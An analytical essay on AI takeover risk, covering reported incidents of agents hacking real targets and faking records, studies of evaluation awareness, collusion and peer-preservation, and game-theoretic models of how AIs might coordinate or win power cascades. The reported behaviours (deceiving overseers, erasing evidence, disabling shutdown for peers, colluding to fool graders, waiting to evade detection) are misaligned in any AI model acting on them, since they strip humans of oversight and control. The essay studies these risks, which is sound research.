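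In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent altered the record of its actions to appear harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real harm. It added that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

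UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Faulty instructions also led some of them to believe they could not solve the challenge legitimately. But agents behaved this way even in some runs where they had everything they needed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs affected real people or organisations. The company called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It is less clear whether the model knew it was affecting real targets. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the model through simulated copies of the test. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked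 in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

UK AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete their task, and none of them tried to break out of the secure environment, so none of this was a bid for power. Under Carlsmith's conditions, they had a goal and a plan but apparently no use for power that lasted beyond the test. They also took bad risks and exposed themselves over a hacking exercise, which an AI waiting for the right moment would not have done.

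Newer models behave better in similar tests. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models detecting that they are being tested.

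Models seem to act differently when they suspect they are being tested. A LessWrong post by the user cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit in which Anthropic looked for signs of this suspicion inside its models. Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this influence a significant choice in 43% of its transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema notes that Anthropic says little about whether the suspicion made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

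Mythos 5 had two successors by mid-November, less than four months after the incident. That pace corresponds to an *h* of about 0.5, the highest value in the table, and would give a misaligned model good reason to act early unless it expected the next version to share its goals. The risk of discovery, the other part of *h*, may be falling. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening.

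### Whether contained incidents count against a later defeat

An optimist could argue that people should expect incidents like the one in July if AIs act too soon. The agents failed, people found out within days, and UK AISI responded with stricter limits on internet access and plans to monitor its tests as they run. If more capable AIs also reveal themselves while still weak, people will have many chances to learn before one is strong enough to win.

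The incident is good evidence that the first sign of misalignment doesn't have to be a catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence that a catastrophe won't follow, because the AIs that people catch are mostly impatient, and a patient AI would have behaved well in July. The bad risks that today's models take to finish a task are weak evidence of how a future model with longer-term aims and a better sense of its own chances would act.

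Fewer incidents would not show that models are aligned, because a misaligned model that had learned when to hold back would also cause none. Training a model on every lapse developers detect may make it safer, or may only teach it to avoid the lapses they can detect. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in tests as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. Good conduct deserves less weight when the model suspects it is being tested.

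Searching for hidden preparations would be more informative than counting failures. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, which is roughly what Agent-4 does. They found no confirmed cases. Their models included Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which are several generations old, but the result is some evidence that such sabotage was not already common.

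Anthropic ran a much larger search after discovering that its models had broken into real systems during tests by an outside partner. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search, which covered about 481 million transcripts and found four such incidents and nothing else as severe. This suggests that serious break-ins were rare. But the search first selected transcripts that showed signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed an AI quietly preparing offline.

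A better reason to expect some warning is that every copy of the AI would have to wait. Carlsmith notes that copies of one model are likely to be aligned or misaligned together, so one copy that reveals its misalignment can expose the rest. If each of a million copies independently has a one-in-a-million chance of acting too soon in a given month, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. An AI that kept its copies waiting for years would need extraordinary discipline, or enough influence over investigators to have each slip dismissed as a malfunction.

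## Whether several AIs would check one another or join forces

A misaligned AI that hides from people may also have to hide from other AIs. Many people hope that competing AIs would keep one another in check, much as rival states and companies do. This hope assumes that no single AI will dominate and that people will keep some power as a result. But people could lose all power even if no single AI dominates, for example if two AIs divide the world and exclude them. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo argued that if there were only a handful of superintelligent AIs, they would effectively control everything, including the robot armies and the information people see.

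In a simple model where any alliance with more than half of all power wins, people's position depends heavily on which alliances the AIs form.

| Number of AIs | Power of each AI | Power of people | Can people decide who wins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 45% | 10% | Yes, if the AIs oppose each other |
| Three | 30% | 10% | No, because any two AIs have 60%, while people and one AI have 40% |
| Four | 22.5% | 10% | Only if the AIs split two against two |
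| Three | 20% | 40% | Yes, because people need only one AI on their side |

If all the AIs join forces, they win in every row of the table. If they don't, having more of them doesn't always help people. When two AIs are evenly matched, people can decide which one wins even with only 10% of the power, but a third AI gives each of the others a stronger potential ally than people. Helping an ally win also doesn't guarantee a share of the victory, as the Tlaxcalans learned after helping the Spanish conquer Mexico.

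### When many AIs are really one

A million copies of one model could act as a single party or as a million separate ones. Barnett thinks people who talk about what "the AI" will do are too quick to assume a single party. Human plotters have to find one another, agree on a plan and avoid detection, and Barnett expects a billion copies of an AI to face similar problems. The copies might not even want the same thing. If each wanted power for itself, they would be rivals despite having identical characters.

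Copies of the same AI have advantages that human plotters lack. If they have a goal that doesn't refer to themselves, such as filling the world with paperclips, every copy pursues the same outcome, regardless of which one brings it about. Each can also predict what the others will do by considering what it would do itself. And whoever controls their training can change all of them at once.

Developers usually train one base model and then tune it for different jobs. Barnett expects tuning to produce AIs with different goals. Kokotajlo thinks it quite plausible that rival factions will never form, because even AIs from different companies may have learned similar values from similar training. The answer depends on whether tuning changes an AI's ultimate goals or only its manner and skills. Nobody knows how much tuning would change either in a system much more capable than today's.

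Theft can also reduce the number of independent parties. After the theft in *AI 2027*, two hostile countries have AIs from the same family.

Having several companies build AI protects people much better if the companies' mistakes are independent. Suppose each of three companies has a 30% chance of building a misaligned AI. The chance that all three do so is 2.7% if their failures are independent, but 30% if every failure comes from a flaw in the standard training method. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said he was quite uncertain how closely the alignment of different companies' AIs would be linked. He thought three misaligned AIs could probably cooperate, but that it would depend on how similar their goals were.

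### A close race could still have one winner

*AI 2027* has a single leading company mainly because of when the team began writing it. Lifland recalls that in early 2024 OpenAI seemed to be ahead, mostly because it had started using much more computing power before the others did. By the time the scenario was nearly finished, the team suspected the race would be closer, but changing one part of such a detailed story meant changing many others. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely, and that the team could have predicted this by recognising that no company would have most of the computing power.

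Events have so far supported this revision. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and the best Chinese models are some months behind.

A close race could still end with one winner, because a small lead might help a company gain a larger one. In Lifland's first example, a company with a better AI gets more out of every chip, so it might buy chips from its competitors for more than they could earn by keeping them. The leader would then end up with most of the computing power without attacking anyone. This is more likely in a fast takeoff, when a two-month lead could make an AI far more useful.

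The second example is a government that favors one company. If officials used that company's AI for everything and generally did what its chief executive wanted, they could probably crush its competitors, even if the competitors' AIs were almost as good. The AI could lobby to make the arrangement permanent. Filan, the interviewer, suggested that three equally good AIs might instead each influence a third of the government. Lifland thought governments would more likely settle on one AI, but wasn't sure.

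A close race between companies could produce more AIs to check one another, but it could also leave less time to make any of them trustworthy, because companies that don't trust one another may be less willing to slow down.

### Why AIs might side with one another

Hanson finds it implausible that advanced AIs would naturally form a coalition against people. Kokotajlo, who has debated the point with Hanson, thinks AIs would more likely than not stage a coup together once they were likely to succeed, even if they were no better at coordinating than humans.

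Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect AIs to cooperate better than humans do. People are far from perfect at cooperating, and AIs will probably surpass them at this as at other things. AIs may also have methods that people lack, such as reading each other's code. Human societies have learned to cooperate on ever larger scales, and Kokotajlo sees no reason for that trend to stop with AI. Ordinary humans have also organised successful coups, so plotters somewhat smarter than humans should be able to do it too.

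Kokotajlo also argues that people would be the obvious party to exclude. Several AIs and humanity could join forces against one AI instead, but the winners would then have to decide whom to exclude next. If AIs are growing stronger and people are not, people will eventually be more of a burden than a help to their own side. An AI at war might even prefer no human allies, because it could then fight without worrying about harming them. While human support was still useful, the easiest way for an AI to win it might be to make promises it didn't intend to keep.

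Kokotajlo compared people with horses, which never united against humans. Hanson objected that people build AIs, which start out inside human society, working for different owners. Horses did not build humans, and humans never started out as servants of particular horses.

Kokotajlo answered with a story about an imaginary island, Atlantis, which European explorers reach in 1500. High cliffs protect it from invasion, so the Europeans can enter only as traders, servants and slaves. Atlantean law lets the islanders use European technology but forbids them to understand it or to learn European languages. By 1800, Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run almost the entire economy. Kokotajlo thinks the Atlanteans should have feared for their freedom long before then, even though the change was gradual and the Europeans started in humble jobs.

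The story is a good reply to anyone who thinks that gradual change, or AIs starting out as servants, would be protection enough. It is less convincing about coalitions, because it assumes the Europeans would feel they had more in common with each other than with their employers. Hanson and Kokotajlo disagree about whether AIs would feel the same way.

### Why they might not

Barnett argues that AIs will get better at coordinating gradually, so people won't suddenly face a perfectly united group of them. People would first see AIs forming larger and larger alliances, and could respond before these became too dangerous. By the time AIs could cooperate flawlessly, they would probably already be running the world, and Barnett would leave the problem to these more capable successors. A critic replied that the successors might not find a solution, in which case people should have kept control until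 they had one.

Barnett also thinks joint action is difficult for reasons that intelligence doesn't remove. Big organisations are often inefficient because large groups have difficulty sharing information and combining their efforts. In most areas where people compete, such as wealth, business and international politics, one party rarely holds more than 80% of the power. But these examples all involve humans, and one of Barnett's readers asked why the comparison left out the distribution of power among species, where one does dominate.

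An AI that can read another AI's code may still struggle to tell whether the other would betray it. The code of a neural network is mostly a huge list of numbers, and reading it could be like trying to judge a person's honesty from a brain scan. An AI could test a copy of its partner in a simulation, but the copy might realise it was being tested, as today's models sometimes do. AIs would need much better tools for understanding neural networks, and people might be able to use the same tools to find out which AIs were plotting.

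People could also reward an AI for exposing a plot. Suppose *n* AIs with different goals plan to divide everything equally, and their chance of success is *p*. If *R* is the value of the reward to an AI, as a share of the whole prize, and a failed plot would leave it with nothing, reporting the others pays when

*R* > *p* / *n*

If a plot has a 60% chance of success and the AIs in it would split everything equally, people would have to offer one of three plotters more than 20% of everything to inform on the others, but one of twelve only a little over 5%. Larger conspiracies are therefore easier to break, as long as their members want different things. Copies with a shared goal don't divide the prize, because each counts the group's victory as its own, so each would turn down anything less than 60%. The offer also works only if the AIs believe that people will keep their promise, and if people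 can tell a true accusation from a false one.

Steven Veld's scenario *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, written with help from the AI Futures Project, shows how hard that last part could be. It keeps the timeline of *AI 2027* but adds two American rivals only a month behind the leader. When researchers begin to suspect the leading company's AI, Agent-4, it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. The copy allies with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned. To make sure neither betrays the other, the two merge into a single organisation of hundreds of thousands of copies.

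In America, the president orders Agent-4 and a rival company's aligned AI, Elara-3, to examine each other. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already removed the clearest evidence from its records, and it points out everything suspicious Elara-3 has done. Human experts find the results ambiguous. The president shuts Agent-4 down in America anyway, but it survives abroad and offers its services to dozens of governments.

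The two misaligned AIs later estimate their chance of taking over at only 10%, so they settle for a deal with Elara-3. The misaligned AIs get three quarters of space, and people keep Earth and the remaining quarter. This outcome falls between the extremes that the all-or-nothing claim predicts. People get their share because one of the three AIs is on their side and strong enough to bargain for them. The scenario assumes slightly easier alignment and a somewhat more competent American government than *AI 2027* does.

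In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs also make a deal, but neither acts on behalf of people. They design a joint successor that appears to guarantee peace between the two countries but serves the goals of both AIs.

### Rivals who fight and still dispossess

AIs might take control from people even while fighting one another. Kokotajlo points out that European powers fought each other constantly while they took over much of the world. The conquest of Peru is an extreme case. Francisco Pizarro's side executed his former partner, Diego de Almagro, in 1538, and Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro three years later. Their feud gave the Incas opportunities to resist, but both factions wanted to rule Peru rather than give it back, and Spain kept it.

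Competition among AIs therefore protects people only if at least one powerful AI wants them to keep their power, or gains more from having them as partners than from replacing them. An AI that merely wants its rivals to lose is not enough. An aligned AI would want people to keep their power. A misaligned one might gain more from partnership for a while, just as colonial powers armed local allies against each other, but it would have less reason to keep people as partners as their share of power declined.

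Competition could itself cause the loss of control. In a 2021 essay on multipolar failure, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies. Businesses hand their management to AI because they would otherwise fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, in dealings too fast and complex for anyone to follow. Each does the job its owners gave it, but together they use up things that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. Several companies might see the danger, but any one that stopped would lose its place to another.

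No AI in Critch's story plots against anyone, so a reward for exposing conspirators would not help. The all-or-nothing claim does not cover slow handovers like this one, but the story contradicts the idea that having many competing AIs is enough to keep people in charge.

### How AI agents have treated one another so far

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a difficult hacking test on tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, hoping to learn how to fool the program they thought would grade their work.

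The agents quickly organised themselves. One agent with a large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. Some recruited agents that had nearly used up their budgets, urging them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own results but provide information for everyone else. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

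This weakens Barnett's argument that copies would struggle to organise, just as human plotters do. More than 50 agents found the board within hours of the first message, although nobody had told them to look for it. They cooperated, but some disputes broke out, and cases of impersonation led them to invent a system for signing messages.

The incident is much weaker evidence about AIs with different makers or goals. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many also had impossible tasks, and a trick that fooled the marking program could help them all. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. The 90% figure covers only agents already using the board, and most of the tens of thousands of agents never used it.

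*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested cooperation between different models more directly. Two agents had to check each other's work under a rule they couldn't satisfy, and they earned a reward that encouraged them to approve the work anyway. Once pairs had got into the habit of approving unchecked work, some continued even after learning that the reward had stopped. When a new agent replaced one of the pair, it never approved unchecked work without a reward. If the reward was still in place, the collusion started again, even when the newcomer was a different model.

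This suggests that having different makers doesn't prevent collusion when both agents benefit from it. But erasing the agents' memories ended the collusion every time, as did repairing the fault that had made honest checking impossible. After the repair, the former colluders rejected faulty work as reliably as new agents did. An AI with firm long-term goals might be harder to reform.

Agents can also end up acting alike without a reward. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Öz (2026) describes an experiment in which agents came to agree on one of two meaningless options. But groups of agents don't always cooperate. In *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»*, a Norwegian news report, Knudsen (2026) reports that an Anthropic experiment led to both price-fixing and sabotage.

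*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter and colleagues, tested whether AIs protect each other from people by giving eight models routine jobs that affected another AI. For example, a model might have to mark the other AI's answers, knowing that the company would shut that AI down if it scored low. Nobody asked the models to protect the other AI, and all they knew about it was how it had treated them. All eight still sometimes protected it by raising its score, switching off the shutdown mechanism or copying it to another server. They did this more often for AIs that had cooperated with them, in up to 99% of cases.

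These results may reflect a general reluctance to harm colleagues, which is a simpler explanation than solidarity among AIs. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the experiment with five of the models and confirmed that they favoured cooperative AIs, although some of the rates were quite different. It then replaced the AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and the four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI. Such a reluctance would still make the models unreliable supervisors, but it would not give them a reason to side with AIs against people.

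The original experiments also provide little evidence about loyalty between AIs from different companies. In the standard set-up, which Potter and colleagues describe in *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, both AIs come from the same model family. A model that bends the rules to save another AI in a fictional office might also behave differently if that AI asked for help in seizing power.

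There is less evidence on whether AIs would expose one another. The Hugging Face investigation provides some, because Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the evidence. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and only six days at OpenAI. Sol helped them uncover serious misconduct, including by copies of itself, and they didn't notice it lying. But it made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of the agent it was investigating, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A model from another company would have been more independent, though Cahyono's results suggest that its independence could depend on what it stood to gain.

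## How expectations of victory can decide a power struggle

An AI deciding whether to join a plot or report it will consider which side is likely to win, as an army officer would during a coup. If everyone in that position backs the side they expect to win, their support makes the expectation come true. Political scientists call backing the likely winner bandwagoning. The opposite is balancing, which means joining others against the strongest side.

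Bandwagoning could produce a total victory without a fast takeoff or a decisive advantage. An AI that started with a tenth of the world's power could end up with nearly all of it if enough others believed it would.

### A riot that depends on one person

The classic example is a riot, described by the sociologist Mark Granovetter in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must join the riot before that person will. The risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, so people who are less eager to riot or more afraid of arrest have higher thresholds.

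Suppose each of 100 people in a square has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins, and the thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. A newspaper would probably report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

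The general rule is that

share rioting next = share of people whose threshold is no higher than the share rioting now

and the riot stops growing when the two sides are equal. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the rule gives about four rioters. If it is 13, nearly everyone riots.

Real people don't follow their thresholds so exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulates people who occasionally join too early, hold back or drop out, with an average error rate of about 3% in one version. Most of the unpredictability disappeared, because someone who joins a little early can bridge a small gap between thresholds. Errors can also start a riot that has no natural instigator. If everyone's threshold is 1, nobody acts until someone does so by mistake. These effects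 grow with the size of the group, so one missing person is unlikely to hold back a very large group. But cascades can still stall well short of what most people would have liked.

### Why an even split tips over

A contest between people and an AI adds something to the riot, because each new supporter also changes who is likely to win. Let *x* be the share of all power on the AI's side. The contest formula used earlier then becomes

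chance that the AI wins = *x*^*k* / (*x*^*k* + (1 − *x*)^*k*)

where *k* again measures how much a small advantage counts. Suppose a government or company gains 1 if it ends up on the winning side and 0 if it doesn't, and is too small to change the result by itself. It should join the AI whenever the AI's chance of winning is above one half. The table uses *k* = 4.

| Share of power on the AI's side | Chance that the AI wins | What undecided parties do |
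|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | Side with people |
| 45% | 31% | Side with people |
| 50% | 50% | Either |
| 55% | 69% | Side with the AI |
| 90% | 99.98% | Side with the AI |

Very uneven splits of power are stable. If the AI has 10% of the power and parties with another 5% join it by mistake, its chance of winning is still only about 0.1%, so they have good reason to switch back. An even split is unstable. If parties with just 1% of the power move to the AI, its chance of winning rises to 54%, so everyone else does better by following them, and each party that follows raises the chance further. The same happens in reverse if the 1% move to the human side.

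The more decisive a small advantage in power is, the less the undecided parties' preferences matter. Suppose a party finds helping an AI so wrong that it would give up 0.4 to avoid it. It will then join only if the AI's chance of winning is above 70%. To reach that chance, the AI needs 70% of the power when *k* is 1, but only 55% when *k* is 4.

Parties that never change sides limit how far a cascade can go. If people can always count on 30% of all power, and the AI on 10%, the AI's share can still settle at either 10%, where its chance of winning is close to zero, or 70%, where it is about 97%. But if people can count on more than half, no cascade towards the AI can start, because its chance of winning never reaches 50%.

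### What coups show about belief

Military coups are the best source of evidence on such power struggles. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, argues in the 2014 book *Seizing Power* that coups are coordination games, in which each officer wants to do what the other officers are doing, rather than battles won by the stronger side or elections won by the more popular one. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh studied coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and spent hundreds of hours interviewing people about seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981.

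In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of the book, historian Danny Orbach (2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh their politics had little to do with which side they took. They chose the side that seemed more likely to win, for their own sake and their soldiers'. Both sides in a coup want to rule an intact country, so those who think they are losing usually give up or flee.

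This is why plotters try to capture the radio station. In a 2019 interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups*, Singh explained that an officer must believe that the coup will succeed and that all the other officers believe it too. A broadcast can achieve this because everyone hears it at once and knows that everyone else has heard it. Singh was explaining why Juan Guaidó, the Venezuelan opposition leader, had just failed to bring down the government after announcing an uprising on Twitter before dawn. In GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó’s “Coup” Failed*, Singh added that a viral tweet reaches perhaps 2% of a population over five days. Guaidó also appeared with low-ranking soldiers behind him, but a few generals would have been much more convincing.

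Coup success rates by rank fit this account. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) counts 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded 76.4% of the time, and other officers 29% of the time. A chief of staff who claims that the whole army supports the coup is easier to believe than a captain who makes the same claim. But a chief of staff may also command more troops and know more of the right people, so the gap doesn't separate the effect of belief from the effect of strength.

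The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 separates the effect of expectations from that of force more clearly, because the stronger side lost. As Orbach summarises Singh's account, the plotters had far more force than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. But Yeltsin's camp persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting in large numbers. The plotters began to doubt that anyone would obey them and called off their attack on the parliament building at the last moment. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

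About half of coup attempts succeed. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, found 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) left the plotters in power for at least seven days. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts, a success rate of 54%. It also lists 281 conspiracies, and counting them as failures lowers the rate to 41%.

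These figures show that small groups have often won control of a whole state, and that would-be rulers often misjudge their chances. They don't show that power struggles rarely end in compromise, because both lists classify every open attempt as a success or a failure, even if it led to a power-sharing deal or a long civil war. Powell and Thyne note that most attempts are bloodless, but many have set off civil wars. Plotters tend to act when their chances look reasonable, so a success rate of one half doesn't mean that any group of officers could win half the time.

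Orbach accepts Singh's basic idea but thinks there are limits to what plotters can make others believe. In July 1944, the German officers who had tried to kill Hitler assured their colleagues that the whole army was behind them. Many believed this for a few hours, until the radio announced that Hitler was alive. Even supporters then began to desert the plot, because both sides assumed that soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he lived. In Tokyo in February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of the city centre, and some undecided officers considered joining them. Once the emperor ordered the army to put the rebellion down, nobody with influence could support it. Orbach concludes that ideology and civilians matter more than Singh allows, and points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from a single country.

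Singh and Orbach also explain the failed 2016 Turkish coup differently. Orbach thinks the rebels followed Singh's advice by taking over a major television station, but lost anyway because President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, Singh said that plotters must also shut down the stations they aren't using. Both explanations imply that one side has more trouble making its victory look inevitable when the other can still address the public.

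Expectations can also be wrong for years. The economist Timur Kuran argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) that people who come to dislike their government hide their dislike for as long as the opposition looks weak. A government that seems unshakeable can then fall after a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied this to the East European revolutions of 1989. By hiding what they thought, citizens had given governments they despised "an aura of invincibility" and had misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising. Because people hide their views, the theory explains why revolutions surprise everyone but is little help in predicting them.

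### Why states often resist the strongest side

If bandwagoning were the rule everywhere, one country would probably have conquered the world long ago. In *The origins of alliances*, the political scientist Stephen Walt found that states forming alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 joined forces against a threatening power more often than they sided with it. Walt explained in a 1985 article, quoted by the blog To Prove Nothing, that allying with a dominant power means "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence", so it is safer to join states that couldn't dominate their allies.

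Balancing alliances are also easier to trust. Wikisum's *Walt*, a summary of the book, explains that each member joins to defend itself and needs no further reason to keep its word. A state that sides with the stronger power needs that power to give something up as proof that it won't turn on its ally later.

Walt's theory allows for exceptions. States may give in when no allies are available, or change sides once a war is under way. Some also join the stronger side for gain rather than safety, as the title of Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) suggests. Italy declared war on France in June 1940, less than two weeks before France signed an armistice with Germany.

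Schweller contrasts two pictures of world politics. In a bandwagoning world, a small local disturbance spreads through the whole system, while in a balancing world, separate regions regulate themselves and the disturbance stays local. The contrast also suggests two futures for an AI that seizes a single country. If neighbouring governments united against it, every gain would bring it more enemies, and control of the world could remain divided. If they made deals with it instead, other countries would soon come under its control.

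Walt's evidence gives some reason to expect resistance, but the states he studied usually had months or years to form alliances and could see whom to fear. Walt argues that states respond to threats rather than to power alone, and aggressive intentions make a state more threatening. An AI that seemed helpful could therefore become very powerful without provoking an alliance against it. By the time its intentions were clear, resisting might look hopeless, and that is one of the situations in which states tend to give in.

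### The danger of joining late

Even a party that is sure the AI will win may have little to gain by joining it. The political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that when winners divide a fixed prize taken from the losers, they want a coalition just large enough to win, because any extra member would take a share without being needed.

Suppose an AI has 40% of all power and three groups have 15%, 20% and 25%. Any coalition with more than half is certain to win, and its members divide the prize in proportion to their power. If the AI allies with only the smallest group, it gets 73% of the prize. If all three groups join, it gets 40%. The AI should therefore accept the smallest group and turn the other two away.

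Riker expected leaders who are unsure of winning to want a larger coalition. If the contest follows the formula above with *k* = 4, the AI and the smallest group win only 69% of the time, and the AI gets 50% of the prize on average. It does better with the largest group, which gives it a 92% chance of winning and an average of 57% of the prize. It still has no reason to add the other two groups, so the bandwagon stops before everyone joins. The result is still unbalanced, because the groups outside the coalition will probably lose everything.

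The winner might also get rid of its supporters afterwards. Let *q* be the chance that a party that joins the AI does well if the AI wins, and let *u* be the chance for a party that opposed it. As before, a party that sided with people gets 1 if people win, and one that sided with the AI gets 0. Joining the AI pays when

chance that the AI wins > 1 / (1 + *q* − *u*)

Only the difference between *q* and *u* matters. The table shows how strong the AI must look before an undecided party will join it.

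| *q* − *u* | Chance of winning the AI needs | Share of power it needs, *k* = 1 | Share of power it needs, *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 67% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 91% | 64% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 99% | 76% |
| 0 | Nobody joins | – | – |

Distrust makes a cascade harder to start but prevents it only if supporters expect no better treatment than opponents. When the AI already looks almost certain to win, even a slight advantage is reason enough to join, because the alternative is to lose with everyone else. If the AI is known to accept supporters only until it has enough, latecomers gain nothing by joining (*q* − *u* falls to zero) and the cascade ends. However, if the AI has 70% of the power by then and *k* = 4, it would still win 97% of the time.

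An AI can widen the gap by raising *q* or lowering *u*. It can raise *q* by promising rewards to its supporters, but it would have to convince them that it would keep the promise after it no longer needed them. The same problem arises in bargains with a growing power. Lowering *u* is easier, because the AI can carry out a threat to destroy whoever resists while the fighting is still going on. Cortés did this when he burned Tlaxcalan villages before Tlaxcala became his ally.

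Human supporters would have particular reason to worry. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on people who might use AI to seize power, points out that even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can therefore demand something in return. A ruler with enough AI could replace them all, including the allies who made the coup possible. A misaligned AI with its own robots would need people even less. If officials understood this, *q* − *u* would be close to zero for them, and few would join willingly. But many might not understand it, or might hope to be among the few the AI kept.

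Other AIs could be less fearful. An AI that shares the leader's goals doesn't mind being discarded as long as those goals are met, so the risk in the table hardly applies to it. A cascade is therefore likely to spread more easily among copies of one model than among a mix of governments and companies.

### Who would tip a contest with an AI

Paul Christiano described a cascade of this kind in the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In one of its scenarios, influence-seeking AIs have spread through the economy and behave well to keep their positions. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster causes a few of them to start behaving badly. This makes the shock worse, and more systems conclude that good behaviour no longer serves them. Christiano called the result a correlated automation failure. The essay relies on reasoning and was written when AI agents ran almost nothing, but it shows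 how many separate decisions could lead to a total loss of control that no one planned.

In his later talk on two equilibria, Christiano explained what could move the world from one to the other. A war would make strange behaviour harder to notice and correct. AIs that thought it was time to act against humans could tell others. Each AI that joined would make the situation look more chaotic and a human defeat more likely, which would persuade others to join. Fewer AIs would be needed to start the process if it were easier for them to win together.

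Training that teaches AIs to avoid only the lapses developers can detect could make this worse. Christiano warned that an AI might conclude that half-measures fail and that it should act only on a large scale. In Granovetter's terms, such training removes the people with thresholds of 0 and 1 and leaves those with thresholds of 30. There would be fewer incidents, and a small provocation would have no effect, but a shock that disabled a third of the world's safeguards at once might still set off all the other AIs.

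Copies of a single model would probably have almost the same threshold for joining a revolt, so support could grow especially abruptly. If every copy would join once 30% had done so, a revolt by 25% would fail, while one by 30% would become unanimous. The behavior of the OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face hints at this, but it was not a clear case of bandwagoning because there was no contest in which they could pick a winner.

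The researcher Carl Shulman has described how support for a rogue AI could build up as other AIs, then officials and eventually whole countries sided with an apparent winner. Whose support mattered most would depend on how far automation had gone. Early on, the most important people would be those who could switch things off, such as the managers of data centres and power grids, and the officials who could order them to. An AI would only need to make them hesitate. Officers who weren't sure whether their orders were genuine, or whether anyone else was obeying, might wait a few hours to see what happened.

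Later, other companies' AIs would probably decide the outcome by choosing which side to join. In *Carl Shulman*, a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman estimated that a year's output of advanced chips could run AIs equivalent to hundreds of millions of workers, which is close to Karnofsky's figure for copies of a single system. If most of those AIs changed sides, that would affect the outcome much more than any general's choice.

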